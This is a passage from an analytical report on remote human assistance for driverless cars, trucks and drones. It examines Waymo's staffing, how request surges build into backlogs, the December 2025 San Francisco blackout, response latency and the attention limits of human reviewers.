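The roughly 70 agents that Waymo had on duty in February 2026 had about 10.6 seconds for each mile the fleet drove, as calculated in the previous section. If they were busy 70% of the time, they would spend about 7.4 seconds per mile on requests. At 20 seconds per request, they could handle at most one request every 2.7 miles. At 60 seconds, the limit would be one every 8.1 miles. Waymo has published neither its average handling time nor how busy its agents are, so these limits depend on assumed values. They are not estimates of how often the cars request help.

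The staffing figures are also compatible with a request rate far below the ceiling. If the cars sent one request every 50 miles and each took 20 seconds, the offered load would be 2.6, and the 70 agents would spend about 4% of their time on requests. The company could still need that large a reserve, because it has to cover peaks, surges, collisions and several certificates in four places.

Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 agents gives about 43 vehicles per agent, but a Waymo agent deals with only one car at a time. This usually takes seconds, according to McNamara, and the agent then returns to the pool and may next be assigned to any other car in the fleet. The ratio describes staffing, not how many cars a person watches at once. Comparing it with the five cars that people watched most effectively in the Coventry study therefore doesn't show that Waymo's agents have too much to do.

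The ratio also depends on which cars and which people one counts. Waymo's fleet drives about 24,000 miles an hour, averaged over the week. If cars on the road average 12 mph, about 2,000 are out at a typical moment, or 28 per agent on duty. At 20 mph, it would be about 1,200 cars, or 17 per agent. To keep 70 agents on duty around the clock, Waymo would need at least 294 working 40-hour weeks, or one for about every ten vehicles in its fleet.

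In his letter, McNamara lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among the information Waymo considers confidential, but he also gives the number of agents on duty and the size of the fleet. The company must be withholding something more detailed than the overall ratio, which can be calculated from those two numbers. Perhaps it is withholding the ratios it plans for by city or hour, which would be much more useful for judging whether it has enough people at the busiest times.

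### Comparing ratios between fleets

Ratios for different fleets are comparable only if the people do similar work. It also matters whether a company has achieved the ratio in service or researchers obtained it in a simulation.

| Case | Vehicles per person | Status | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis, Waymo | 43 in the fleet per agent on duty | Achieved, February 2026 | Answers requests |
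| Driverless cars, Moran | About 5 | Best result in a simulator with human participants | Watches continuously |
| Military drones, Cummings and Mitchell | 4 | Number set by the experimenters | Supervises and changes plans |
| Freight trucks, Madadi and colleagues | 1.7 to 2.5 | Computer simulation | Drives every trip remotely |

The truck figures come from Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*. They simulated Dutch freight tours in which a remote driver takes over a truck at departure, drives the whole trip and is free again while the truck loads or unloads. Avoiding any delay required at most 0.6 operators per truck, and 0.4 were enough if the company accepted small delays.

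These ratios are low because the operators do all the driving. A truck that spends half the working day on the road needs an operator for half the day, so each operator can serve at most two trucks on average without delaying departures, however many operators share the work. The model also leaves out everything a truck driver does besides driving. Someone still has to do that work, so the 40% to 60% labor saving that Madadi and colleagues calculate is probably too high for the whole job.

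In Aurora's driverless trucks, the software drives and remote specialists only advise it. The number of trucks per specialist should therefore be much higher than two, but Interiano gave no figure, although Markey had asked for internal policies on operator-to-vehicle ratios. Interiano did disclose that the specialists work 12-hour shifts at two sites, in Texas and Pennsylvania.

The Chinese operators Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide use remote driving as well as advice, so a single ratio of vehicles to staff would combine two kinds of work. Even a small amount of remote driving can take up much of the staff's time. If 95% of requests need 20 seconds of advice and 5% need five minutes of remote driving, the average handling time is 34 seconds, and the workload is 70% higher than if advice were always enough.

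For delivery drones, the meaning of a ratio depends mainly on whether it counts every aircraft the company owns or only those in the air. Researchers write m:N when m operators share N aircraft. If three operators share 100 drones and a quarter of the drones are flying at any moment, each operator has about 33 drones in total and about eight in the air. The number in the air is closer to the workload. The experiment by Cummings and Mitchell is only a loose guide to that workload, because their drones had changing targets and a delivery drone usually flies a planned route. But a drone in the air cannot pull over and wait for an operator as a car can, so drone operators may need more spare capacity than car operators to handle the same number of requests.

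The law has left companies largely free to decide how many vehicles each remote operator serves. When Goodall reviewed state rules in 2020, none of the US states that regulated remote operation required a separate operator for each vehicle. A legal ratio is not evidence that people can do the work, because the states had set no number for anyone to test.

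## Surges, when many systems ask at once

The staffing rules for a shared pool of reviewers assume that requests arrive independently. This is roughly true of requests about double-parked vans, but many requests arrive together when a power cut darkens a hundred traffic signals, a storm floods the streets, a phone network fails or a software error makes every car in a fleet hesitate at the same kind of sign. A company that has staffed for its average load, plus a margin for ordinary randomness, then has too few reviewers until the shared cause ends.

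### Why size gives less protection

Requests with a shared cause rise together, so their peaks don't cancel out in a large fleet as those of independent requests partly do.

*How to Staff when Customers Arrive in Batches* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) calculates how many people a service needs when requests arrive in groups. It starts from remote assistance for driverless cars, but its results apply to any such service. In its model, batches of requests arrive at random times and a pool of people answers them, each person taking one request at a time. If large batches double in size, the company needs about twice as many people to keep the same chance that a request has to wait, so there is no economy of scale. When batches become both larger and more frequent, there is some economy of scale, but less than with independent requests.

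A formula for a simple case makes the difference visible. If there are always enough reviewers and handling times are exponential, the number who are busy varies around the offered load, a, by a typical amount (the standard deviation) of

√(a × (n + 1) / 2)

where n is the number of requests in each batch. When n is 1, this reduces to √a, the quantity in the square-root staffing rule. The table applies the formula to two of the hypothetical fleets from the previous section. It assumes that a shared cause affecting 10 cars in the smaller fleet would affect 100 in the larger one.

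| Vehicles | Offered load | Typical variation, independent requests | Typical variation, batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 6.8 (batches of 10) |
| 10,000 | 83 | 9.1 | 65 (batches of 100) |

When the fleet grows tenfold, the variation roughly triples for independent requests but grows nearly tenfold for batches.

The number of reviewers a company needs therefore depends partly on where it adds cars. If it adds them in a city it already serves, a local power cut can stop more cars at once. A power cut rarely affects both that city and a new one, so a single pool of reviewers for both can be smaller than two separate pools combined, although a software error can reach every city at once.

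Daw and colleagues also show that two simpler ways of calculating staff fail when requests arrive in batches of 100. Treating the batches as single requests that arrive 100 times as often gives too few people, because the requests in a batch actually arrive at the same moment. Calculating the staff for one request per batch and multiplying by 100 gives too many, because this gives each request in the batch its own team, unable to help with the others.

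In an earlier version of this work, the same researchers estimated how many people the kind of remote center described in the previous section would need for a fleet of driverless taxis. They assumed that each call for help produced 100, 250 or 500 one-minute tasks, and that the taxis called for help as often as Cruise's test cars disengaged in San Francisco in 2018, about once every 5,200 miles. Doubling the number of tasks per call doubled the staff. With 500 tasks per call, a fleet of 1,000 taxis still needed no more people than it would with a safety driver in every car.

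That result is encouraging only for ordinary days. The calculation treated each batch as one car consulting many people and calls from different cars as independent, so it does not cover a blackout. Disengagements in testing are also a poor substitute for requests in service. The mathematics of batches applies to surges better than the taxi numbers do, since Daw and colleagues argue that a fast enough burst of separate requests behaves much like a true batch.

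In the published version, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2025) applied the model to Covid-19 contact tracing in New York City. They found that the tracing agency's decision to staff above national recommendations had significant benefits, and that changing the pattern in which cases reached the tracers might have brought more. They also warn that a service can have low utilization and still make people wait. Suppose 70 reviewers receive 210 requests at once every hour, and each request takes exactly 20 seconds. The reviewers are busy for one minute in 60, so a manager who looked only at utilization would conclude that the center had far too many staff, yet two-thirds of the requests have to wait.

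### How a backlog builds and clears

A longer surge does more damage. Suppose again that 70 reviewers take 20 seconds per request, so together they can clear 210 a minute. On a normal evening, 150 requests arrive each minute and the reviewers are busy 71% of the time. A power cut then raises arrivals to 250 a minute for half an hour.

The backlog grows by 40 requests a minute and reaches 1,200 after 30 minutes. A car that sends a request at that point waits nearly six minutes, because the reviewers handle 210 requests a minute. When arrivals fall back to 150 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 60 a minute, so clearing it takes another 20 minutes. Over the two hours that include the surge, requests arrive at an average of 175 a minute, well within what the reviewers can handle.

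At its peak, demand exceeds capacity by only 19%. But of the 10,500 requests that arrive before the queue clears, about 6,800 wait more than two minutes. If the cars cannot move while they wait, each of those stops is long enough to count as a stoppage event under California's reporting rules.

Small changes in capacity have large effects too. With 84 reviewers instead of 70, the center could clear 252 requests a minute and no lasting backlog would form. If the 14 extra people started work ten minutes into the surge, the backlog would peak at about 400 and the wait would stay under two minutes. But if arrivals rose to 500 a minute, the center would need 167 reviewers to keep up.

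### When stopped cars create more requests

The example assumes that delays do not create new requests. On a street, they can, because a car that waits in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle for the cars behind it. Smith noticed in images from the San Francisco blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others.

Suppose each request that has to wait leads on average to 0.2 further requests, and each of those does the same. Each original request then becomes 1.25 requests in total (1/(1 − 0.2)). In the surge above, arrivals rise to about 312 a minute instead of 250, and the backlog after half an hour is about 3,100 instead of 1,200. Once the power returns, follow-on requests keep arrivals at about 188 a minute, so the queue takes well over two hours to clear. If each delayed request led to 0.29 others, the queue would never clear unless the company removed cars or brought in more reviewers.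 These ratios are invented, and a real one would depend on the width of the streets and how many robotaxis use them.

Delays also depend on the order in which reviewers answer requests. Smith suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of reviewers alone would cause. Freeing the car at the front of a line may release five behind it, which reviewers cannot help until it moves. A system that treats each car as an independent case cannot easily identify the front car.

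A vehicle that waits too long for an answer can also break down. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio after a fireworks display, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and needed towing. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that the cars had drained their batteries while idling and blocked traffic for hours. A remote reviewer cannot help a car with a flat battery, so roadside crews have to deal with it, and they take far longer over each vehicle.

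### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission on 30 January. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes the software sends a human agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the reply.

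Some traffic signals were dark by noon, and Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm the company began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm confirmation requests rose well above normal. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions for them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or return them to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

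829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They had 1,593 stoppage events, an average of nearly two per car. More than 96% of these events ended with the car driving on autonomously. In the rest, people retrieved the cars manually, including some that had parked out of the way of traffic.

Waymo reasonably cautions that some of these stops had causes other than dark signals, such as erratic human drivers, heavier congestion, and cars yielding behind another stationary vehicle. But that stationary vehicle might itself have been a Waymo car waiting for an answer, so the total may include some stops that the surge indirectly caused.

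The 96% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds because it leaves out how long the stops lasted. A car that drove on after two minutes counts the same as one that drove on after forty. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published three days later. Dividing the number of stops by that total would not give a failure rate, because a car that waited ten minutes for confirmation and then crossed safely could appear in both counts.

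According to the post, Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Answering questions about dark signals takes little of the agents' time when there are only a few dozen cars, but with hundreds of cars and a third of the city's signals at risk, the checks produced more questions than the agents could answer promptly.

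### The city's account

At a hearing on 2 March 2026, city officials described a more disruptive day. Mary Ellen Carroll, who directs the Department of Emergency Management, said that problems with the cars began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. Waymo says its serious difficulties began at about 5 pm. Both accounts could be accurate if the early stops were few by Waymo's standards but obvious to the city's dispatchers, and an hourly count of stops would settle the question.

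Carroll's staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually reached the company through its executives. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo said the surge in requests had slowed its responses to both the hotline and the cars. Delays on the hotline matter because a dispatcher may know which car is blocking an ambulance, and the company needs that information to decide which request to answer first.

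At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

The published counts of affected vehicles do not all agree:

- SFCTA writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo's filing gives 1,593 stops by no more than 829 cars, so SFCTA appears to have counted stops as vehicles.
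- SFCTA gives 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's statement that fewer than 4% of the stops ended that way. City officials spoke of more than 60, as Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports.
- Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved themselves, and SFCTA says at least two. Carroll said that responders had to move many, without giving a number.

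San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, also asked why Waymo had kept the service running. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response program, said its protocol is to get riders to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the power company's estimates for restoring power had also proved too optimistic. Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, what its ratio of remote operators to vehicles was, or when it would have more capacity to respond.

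### Preventing the questions

Waymo told the commission in January that it had made two changes. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the supervisors that cars in a region-wide outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, according to Wang.

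An alert saves time only if someone can act on it. In December, nearly an hour passed between the rise in requests and the decision to suspend service, so an earlier warning could have helped. But Cooper's explanation suggests that part of the delay came from a deliberate choice to finish trips, and an alert wouldn't shorten that part unless the company also changed its protocol.

Marking the region prevents requests, because one person's answer in effect serves hundreds of cars. In the worked example, the power cut adds 100 requests a minute. Preventing half of them would keep arrivals at 200 a minute, just below capacity, and no lasting backlog would form. The same method could work at a flooded underpass, where the answer to the first car could close the road to all the others.

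However, a mistake in marking a region could affect every car inside it, whereas wrongly confirming a single junction puts one car at risk. Power also tends to return street by street, so someone has to keep the region's boundary up to date. And the method only works when the cars need the same answer. Fifty cars caught in one traffic jam may each need a different way out.

Success in the next blackout would be only limited evidence of how the cars would perform in an earthquake, which could bring dark signals, rubble, damaged roads and closed bridges at once. Koopman argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. If the phone network also failed, the cars could not send requests for help, however many people were available to answer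 them.

### Reserve staff and the limits of a reserve

Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to expand its staff and be able to bring in many more workers in emergencies. He contrasted the 50-minute hold with the 30 seconds state law allows for answering. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study described earlier and has advised the federal road-safety regulator, told the Cyprus Mail that the government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

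People in such a reserve must already hold the right certificates. Staff who normally do other work at the company could keep a certificate for the few types that surges produce, which would cost much less than paying extra agents to sit idle. Waymo says it has incident managers on duty at all hours and more than 100 specialists on call, but it describes their job as coordinating the company's response. The idea of using workers from companies such as the delivery service DoorDash to help stalled cars also came up at the hearing. These workers might relieve the roadside crews, but not the agents who answer the cars' requests.

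No affordable reserve of remote operators could cover the most extreme case, in which every car in a city needs its own driver. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, considers what would happen if a government stopped automated cars from driving anywhere in a city, for instance by marking its roads as closed on digital maps. He assumes that all driving in the United States is automated, that each car needs help once per 397 hours of operation, as Waymo's test cars did in 2018, and that each request takes five minutes. By the Erlang C formula, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support the whole country. But if all of the about 147,000 vehicles on the road in the Boston area at any moment needed a remote driver at once, there would be nearly eight cars for every operator in the country.

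The true shortage would be worse, because the 19,072 people work in shifts. On Goodall's assumptions, requests keep only about 2,500 people busy at a time on average. But the shortage depends heavily on the kind of help the cars need. If each of the 147,000 cars needed one 20-second answer instead of a driver, those 2,500 people could answer them all in about 20 minutes. The figures therefore suggest that surges are a much bigger problem for designs that fall back on remote driving than for designs that ask people for advice.

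### Taking the cars off the road

A company can also reduce the number of cars on the road before they need help, which lowers the number of requests and leaves fewer cars to block one another. Waymo tried a partial version of this during a storm on 18 November 2026. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded junction at Oak and Cole Streets, and another became disabled elsewhere in San Francisco. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. The pause extended beyond San Francisco to the Peninsula and the South Bay, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi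 Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

Five days later, Waymo acted sooner and withdrew its entire San Francisco service indefinitely from 4 am, ahead of further storms, *Monday Morning Headlines* reports (Barmann, 2026). This is the surest of the remedies, since a parked fleet sends no requests from the road, but it avoids the problem of review instead of solving it. Neither the November floods nor the July traffic jam tested the blackout marking, because something other than dark signals stopped the cars.

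Withdrawing the cars early requires warning and somewhere for them to go. Forecasters can predict a storm days ahead, but an earthquake gives almost no warning. In December the first signals failed about five hours before the requests surged. That would have been enough time, but the outage had also hit the facilities the cars were returning to. The more a city relies on robotaxis, the more people lose their transport when the fleet withdraws, possibly just as they need to leave. Smith and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that account for this dependence, overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications.

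## How quickly an answer must come

Whether reviewers are fast enough depends on how long the exchange takes and how much time the event leaves for an answer. A six-minute wait, like the one at the peak of the surge example, does little harm when a car is parked at a curb, but it makes the answer useless when a truck is approaching a closed lane at full speed.

### The parts of the delay

An answer helps only if

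noticing + sending + queueing + understanding + deciding + returning + acting ≤ deadline

The five middle terms make up the response time. The vehicle also has to notice that it needs help and then act on the answer. Hiring more people shortens the queue, but not the time one person needs to understand a scene.

At 65 mph a vehicle covers about 7 meters in 250 milliseconds, 290 meters in 10 seconds and more than a kilometer in 40 seconds.

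An autonomous system can use up most of the available time before it recognizes a problem. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bike. The software took six seconds to recognize her and determined that it had to brake hard only 1.3 seconds before the collision. A request to a remote operator at that point would have been too late, however good the connection.

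A single problem can also take several rounds of advice. In one form of remote assistance, the reviewer sets waypoints, positions for the vehicle to drive through. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) notes that this method often produces stop-and-go driving because the interaction takes time. If an obstacle needs three rounds of 40 seconds each, the vehicle may block the road for two minutes, even though no single answer was especially slow.

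The reviewer's work may continue after the answer. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) presents a remote-driving process, described by experts, in which the remote driver steers past the difficulty, brings the vehicle to a safe state, hands control back and keeps monitoring until the connection ends. This further work adds to the handling time, and so to the number of people a company needs, even though the vehicle is no longer waiting.

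### From milliseconds to months

When a child runs into the road, a car may have less than a second to start braking, so no remote reviewer can contribute to that decision. At Waymo's median latency, a message takes 0.3 seconds to reach a US center and return, before anyone has looked at the video. After a collision, Waymo sends its staff an alert, which it aims to deliver in about 100 milliseconds, but McNamara writes that the car is designed to pull over whether or not a person confirms the crash.

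When a lane is blocked, the car can usually wait seconds to minutes for an answer. It can slow down or stop in the meantime, and the disruption grows gradually as traffic builds up behind it. Remote assistance is most useful in these cases, and the difference between 10 seconds and two minutes matters.

Reviewers have hours, days or longer to deal with problems they find in records, because the event is over and the aim is to prevent the next one. The deadline depends on how often the problem recurs. If one car a day misreads a sign, and finding and fixing the error takes two weeks, the error occurs about 14 times. In a fleet ten times as large on the same kinds of road, it occurs about 140 times. As a fleet grows, even the slowest form of review has to get faster to keep the number of repeats from rising.

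### What the companies have disclosed

Markey asked the seven companies for the average and worst-case times from a vehicle's request until a person begins to interact, and from the person's intervention until the vehicle carries out the instruction. The first interval includes any time the request spends in a queue. Most of the figures he received, in the letters or in later correspondence with his office, cover only network latency.

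| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centers | 150 ms (median) | Not published |
| Waymo, centers abroad | 250 ms (median) | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

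Markey's office considers the spread a sign that each company sets its own safety threshold, since no federal standard exists. It cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. The limit for remote driving isn't settled either. Mutzenich and colleagues cite T-Systems, a technology company, which holds that a latency above 50 milliseconds makes the remote driver's image too old to be useful.

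Neither limit applies directly to most of the companies in the table, because the staff of six of the seven do not steer. An extra 100 milliseconds makes little difference when staff are telling a stationary car which lane is closed. Latency matters most at Tesla, whose staff may drive a car at up to 10 mph. At that speed a car moves about 1.3 meters in 300 milliseconds. Tesla disclosed no latency figure, but it says it verifies the connection quality before the car accepts any remote command.

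Waymo and Markey's office also disagree about how much distance matters. McNamara argues that the network route matters more than miles, since Waymo's two US sites are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Markey's office replies that latency from the Philippines is two-thirds higher than from the United States. Both statements are true, but the extra latency is a tenth of a second each way, and McNamara says the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

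"A matter of seconds" is the only figure Waymo gave for full response time, and it could mean 3 seconds or 50. Even a precise average would hide the slow cases. Suppose 95% of answers take 5 seconds and the other 5% take two minutes. The average is just under 11 seconds, which is still "a matter of seconds", but a fleet that receives 1,000 answers an hour would have 50 two-minute waits every hour. Slow answers are also probably more common in unfamiliar scenes, which take longer to understand, and during surges, which lengthen the queue.

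The companies have the data to show how large this slow group is. Motional evaluates its agents partly on how long they take to connect to a request and resolve it, and Waymo measures handling time.

### How long people need to understand a scene

The experiment closest to a remote assistant's work comes from Germany. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) tested 34 people aged 23 to 31, all with the kind of degree or technical qualification that German law requires for the job. Each sat at a prototype workstation with seven screens and helped simulated shuttle buses that had stopped. In one task, the bus had stopped because of reflections in a puddle, and the participant had to confirm that it could continue. In another, the participant set waypoints around a parked vehicle, and in a third, chose a new route around a closed road.

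Participants also did some of the tasks while listening to a series of digits and saying whether each one matched the previous digit or, in a harder version, the digit two places back. This simulated the distraction of helping several vehicles at once.

| Task | Average time to accept the request | Average time from acceptance to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that the bus can continue | 6–7 seconds | 29–34 seconds |
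| Setting waypoints around a parked vehicle | 6–8 seconds | 47–54 seconds |
| Choosing a new route | About 6 seconds | 45–54 seconds |

The ranges cover the three levels of distraction. Distraction had no clear effect on how quickly people accepted a request. Completion took about seven seconds longer with the harder digit task than with the easier one, but neither differed significantly from having no digit task. Practice may explain this odd result, because everyone did the undistracted trials first and could have become faster before the digit tasks began.

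Individual times varied a lot. Setting waypoints took 54 seconds on average with the harder digit task, and the standard deviation was 17 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, about one in six would exceed 71 seconds, not counting the time to accept the request.

Trained agents should be faster than these participants, who explored the workstation for five to ten minutes before the experimenter guided them through each task. But the participants had already seen all three situations and knew that a request was coming, advantages that an agent lacks when facing a type of event for the first time.

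Putting the average times for the simplest task into the sum at the start of this section shows how little the network contributes:

| Part | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | 2 seconds | Assumed |
| Sending the request | 0.15 seconds | Waymo's US median |
| Queueing | 1 second | Assumed |
| Accepting the request | 7 seconds | German experiment |
| Understanding, deciding and entering the answer | 33 seconds | German experiment |
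| Returning the answer | 0.15 seconds | Waymo's US median |
| Acting on it | 2 seconds | Assumed |
| Total | About 45 seconds | |

Moving the reviewer from the United States to the Philippines would add 0.2 seconds, less than half a percent of the total. If a practiced agent needed five seconds instead of 40, the total would fall to about 10 seconds, and the network would still account for only 3% of it.

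The time an operator needs can depend heavily on how well the vehicle reports its problem. *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (Scholtz, Antonishek and Young, 2004) analyzed how long operators took to understand the situation when off-road vehicles needed help in arid and wooded terrain. According to Mutzenich and colleagues, operators needed about 29 seconds when the vehicle reported that its planned route had failed, and 162 seconds on average when it could not specify the cause. Robotaxis have far better cameras and maps than the robots of 2004, so the absolute times may no longer apply. But when a vehicle cannot identify why it is stuck, the reviewer still has to diagnose the problem. Such events are likely to be the most unusual ones, so the average time per request could rise even as software removes the easy requests.

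There is more research on drivers inside partly automated cars, though it often measures something narrower. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. A driver can turn the wheel long before understanding the traffic. In one simulator study, drivers had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds on average but took about three seconds to check the mirrors. Other studies suggest that a driver's control of the car may take 20 or even 40 seconds to stabilize fully.

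In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured understanding more directly. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane highway. The clips lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a diagram and said whether each was faster or slower than their own. Accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving once clips lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

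The participants were young drivers looking at one screen, with no real traffic and no control of a vehicle. Still, the difference between seeing the layout and judging speeds helps in comparing kinds of remote work. Someone who advises a stationary car about a closed lane mostly needs the layout. A remote driver who joins moving traffic also needs to judge speeds, and would have to start watching the traffic 20 seconds or more before the maneuver.

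Even drivers inside the car respond poorly when they get too little warning. In studies that Lu and colleagues summarize, only a few drivers handled a hazard safely with two seconds' notice, while those given five or eight seconds did considerably better. In another study, drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a possible hidden pedestrian as accurately as people who had been driving all along.

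The slowest people matter most when a company sets a deadline. Claims Journal (2017) reports that in research by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers who were in no danger took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton argued that designers should accommodate the full range instead of the mean or median. Mutzenich and colleagues expect remote operators to take longer than drivers because they haven't seen how the scene developed. Waymo's agents can rewind the video to see some of that history, but this takes time.

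### What a safe fallback buys

When something blocks the road, the software has to brake within a second, without human help. Once the vehicle has stopped, a person can take seconds or minutes to decide how it should continue. This works only if waiting is safe, which varies between systems.

A truck on a freeway that detects a closure 290 meters ahead reaches it in 10 seconds at 65 mph. Braking steadily to a stop over the same distance takes 20 seconds, which is still less than half the 45 seconds in the example above, and leaves the truck stopped in a live lane. Aurora's rule is that a truck pulls off the freeway if it gets no answer. On a stretch with a usable shoulder, this extends the deadline from seconds to many minutes.

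A bridge or a construction zone may have no shoulder, and even where there is one, a vehicle can stop before reaching it. For vehicles that stop short of the shoulder, Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt the car to move there from a high-speed lane, at 2 mph and with the wheels at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, the company had never used it outside training. At 2 mph, moving 20 meters takes about 22 seconds, plus the time the agent needs to assess the traffic. Mutzenich and colleagues note that people in the industry disagree about whether stopping in a line of traffic is an appropriate fallback.

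A drone can hover while it waits for an answer, but hovering uses the energy it needs to land somewhere safe. Suppose it has 12 minutes of flight left, needs five to get home and must keep two in reserve. It can wait five minutes, which is enough for the 162 seconds that an unexplained problem took in the off-road trials, but not for the six-minute queue in the surge example. After that, it must leave for home without an answer or settle for a closer landing site. If the question is whether the home site is clear, the drone also needs enough battery to reach another site. The fallback therefore has a time limit, which a company could use to decide which drone's request to answer first.

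A car that stops in front of an ambulance may protect its own passengers but endanger the patient. The deadline for an answer can also change while the car's request is in the queue. A car asking about a dark traffic signal may be able to wait two minutes, until an ambulance turns into the street. At 30 mph, an ambulance 200 meters away arrives in 15 seconds. The car has to hear or see it in time and move aside on its own if it can, or otherwise move its request to the front of the queue. Waymo cars did not clear the way in time for an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout.

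A software agent can delete a company's records or send a payment in a fraction of a second, too quickly for anyone to object. If it pauses before an irreversible step like these, a reviewer may have hours to respond. Pausing is easier for a program than for a self-driving truck, which needs time to stop and may block the road. But the agent has to recognize that the step is irreversible, and waiting can cause harm. A payment may be due that afternoon, or a half-finished update may lock customers out of a service until the agent continues.

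What the agent does when nobody replies matters as much as the pause. If it proceeds automatically after ten minutes of silence, a backlog of requests leads to unreviewed actions, whereas if it stays paused or undoes its earlier steps, a backlog only delays the work.

### Advice that goes stale

Even an answer that arrives in time may be based on a scene that has since changed. Markey's office worries that delay could cause a reviewer to give incorrect or outdated guidance. The companies reply that the vehicle guards against this by checking the advice itself. Zoox writes that if the reviewer's video or audio is out of date, the robotaxi will not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk.

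Advice probably goes stale more because of the reviewer's response time than because of network delay. A pedestrian walks about 35 centimeters during a network delay of 250 milliseconds, but more than 50 meters in the 40 seconds that participants in the German experiment needed for the simplest task. Live video lets the reviewer notice such changes if they are still watching the right part of the scene while they enter the answer.

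That check is most reliable for things the vehicle's sensors detect well, such as the cyclist in Waymo's example. It is much less reliable when the car asked for help because it could not interpret what it saw. A car that cannot tell whether a sign closes the lane has no reliable way to reject a wrong or outdated answer about that sign. Markey's office asks whether high latency contributed to the Austin school-bus error. This seems unlikely, since the agent worked at one of Waymo's US centers, where latency is lower.

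Companies can also limit how long an answer remains valid. May Mobility says that its system prevents vehicles from carrying out expired commands. A short limit reduces the risk that a car acts on outdated advice, but the reviewer must start again whenever the car is slow to act. The right limit depends on the question, since "the left lane is closed" may remain true all day but "it is safe to go now" can become false within a second. Reviewers can therefore take much longer to answer when they supply lasting facts and the onboard software decides when to move than when the car needs their permission to move.

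## How good reviewers' judgments are under load

A fast answer is useful only if the reviewer has examined the scene. People examine things less carefully after watching for a long time, when real problems are rare, when a machine has already suggested an answer, or when most alarms are false. Researchers have measured each of these effects, but mostly in laboratories and hospitals, so some results apply to remote reviewers better than others.

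### How attention and judgment fail

People notice fewer signals the longer they keep watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth measured it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) because he wanted to know why wartime radar operators missed submarines. People watched a pointer move around a plain dial, one step a second, and pressed a key when it jumped two steps at once, which happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth.

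This experiment concerns continuous watching, so it applies to a test driver or to someone monitoring a group of cars for trouble. It is much less relevant to a Waymo agent, who has nothing to search for between requests.

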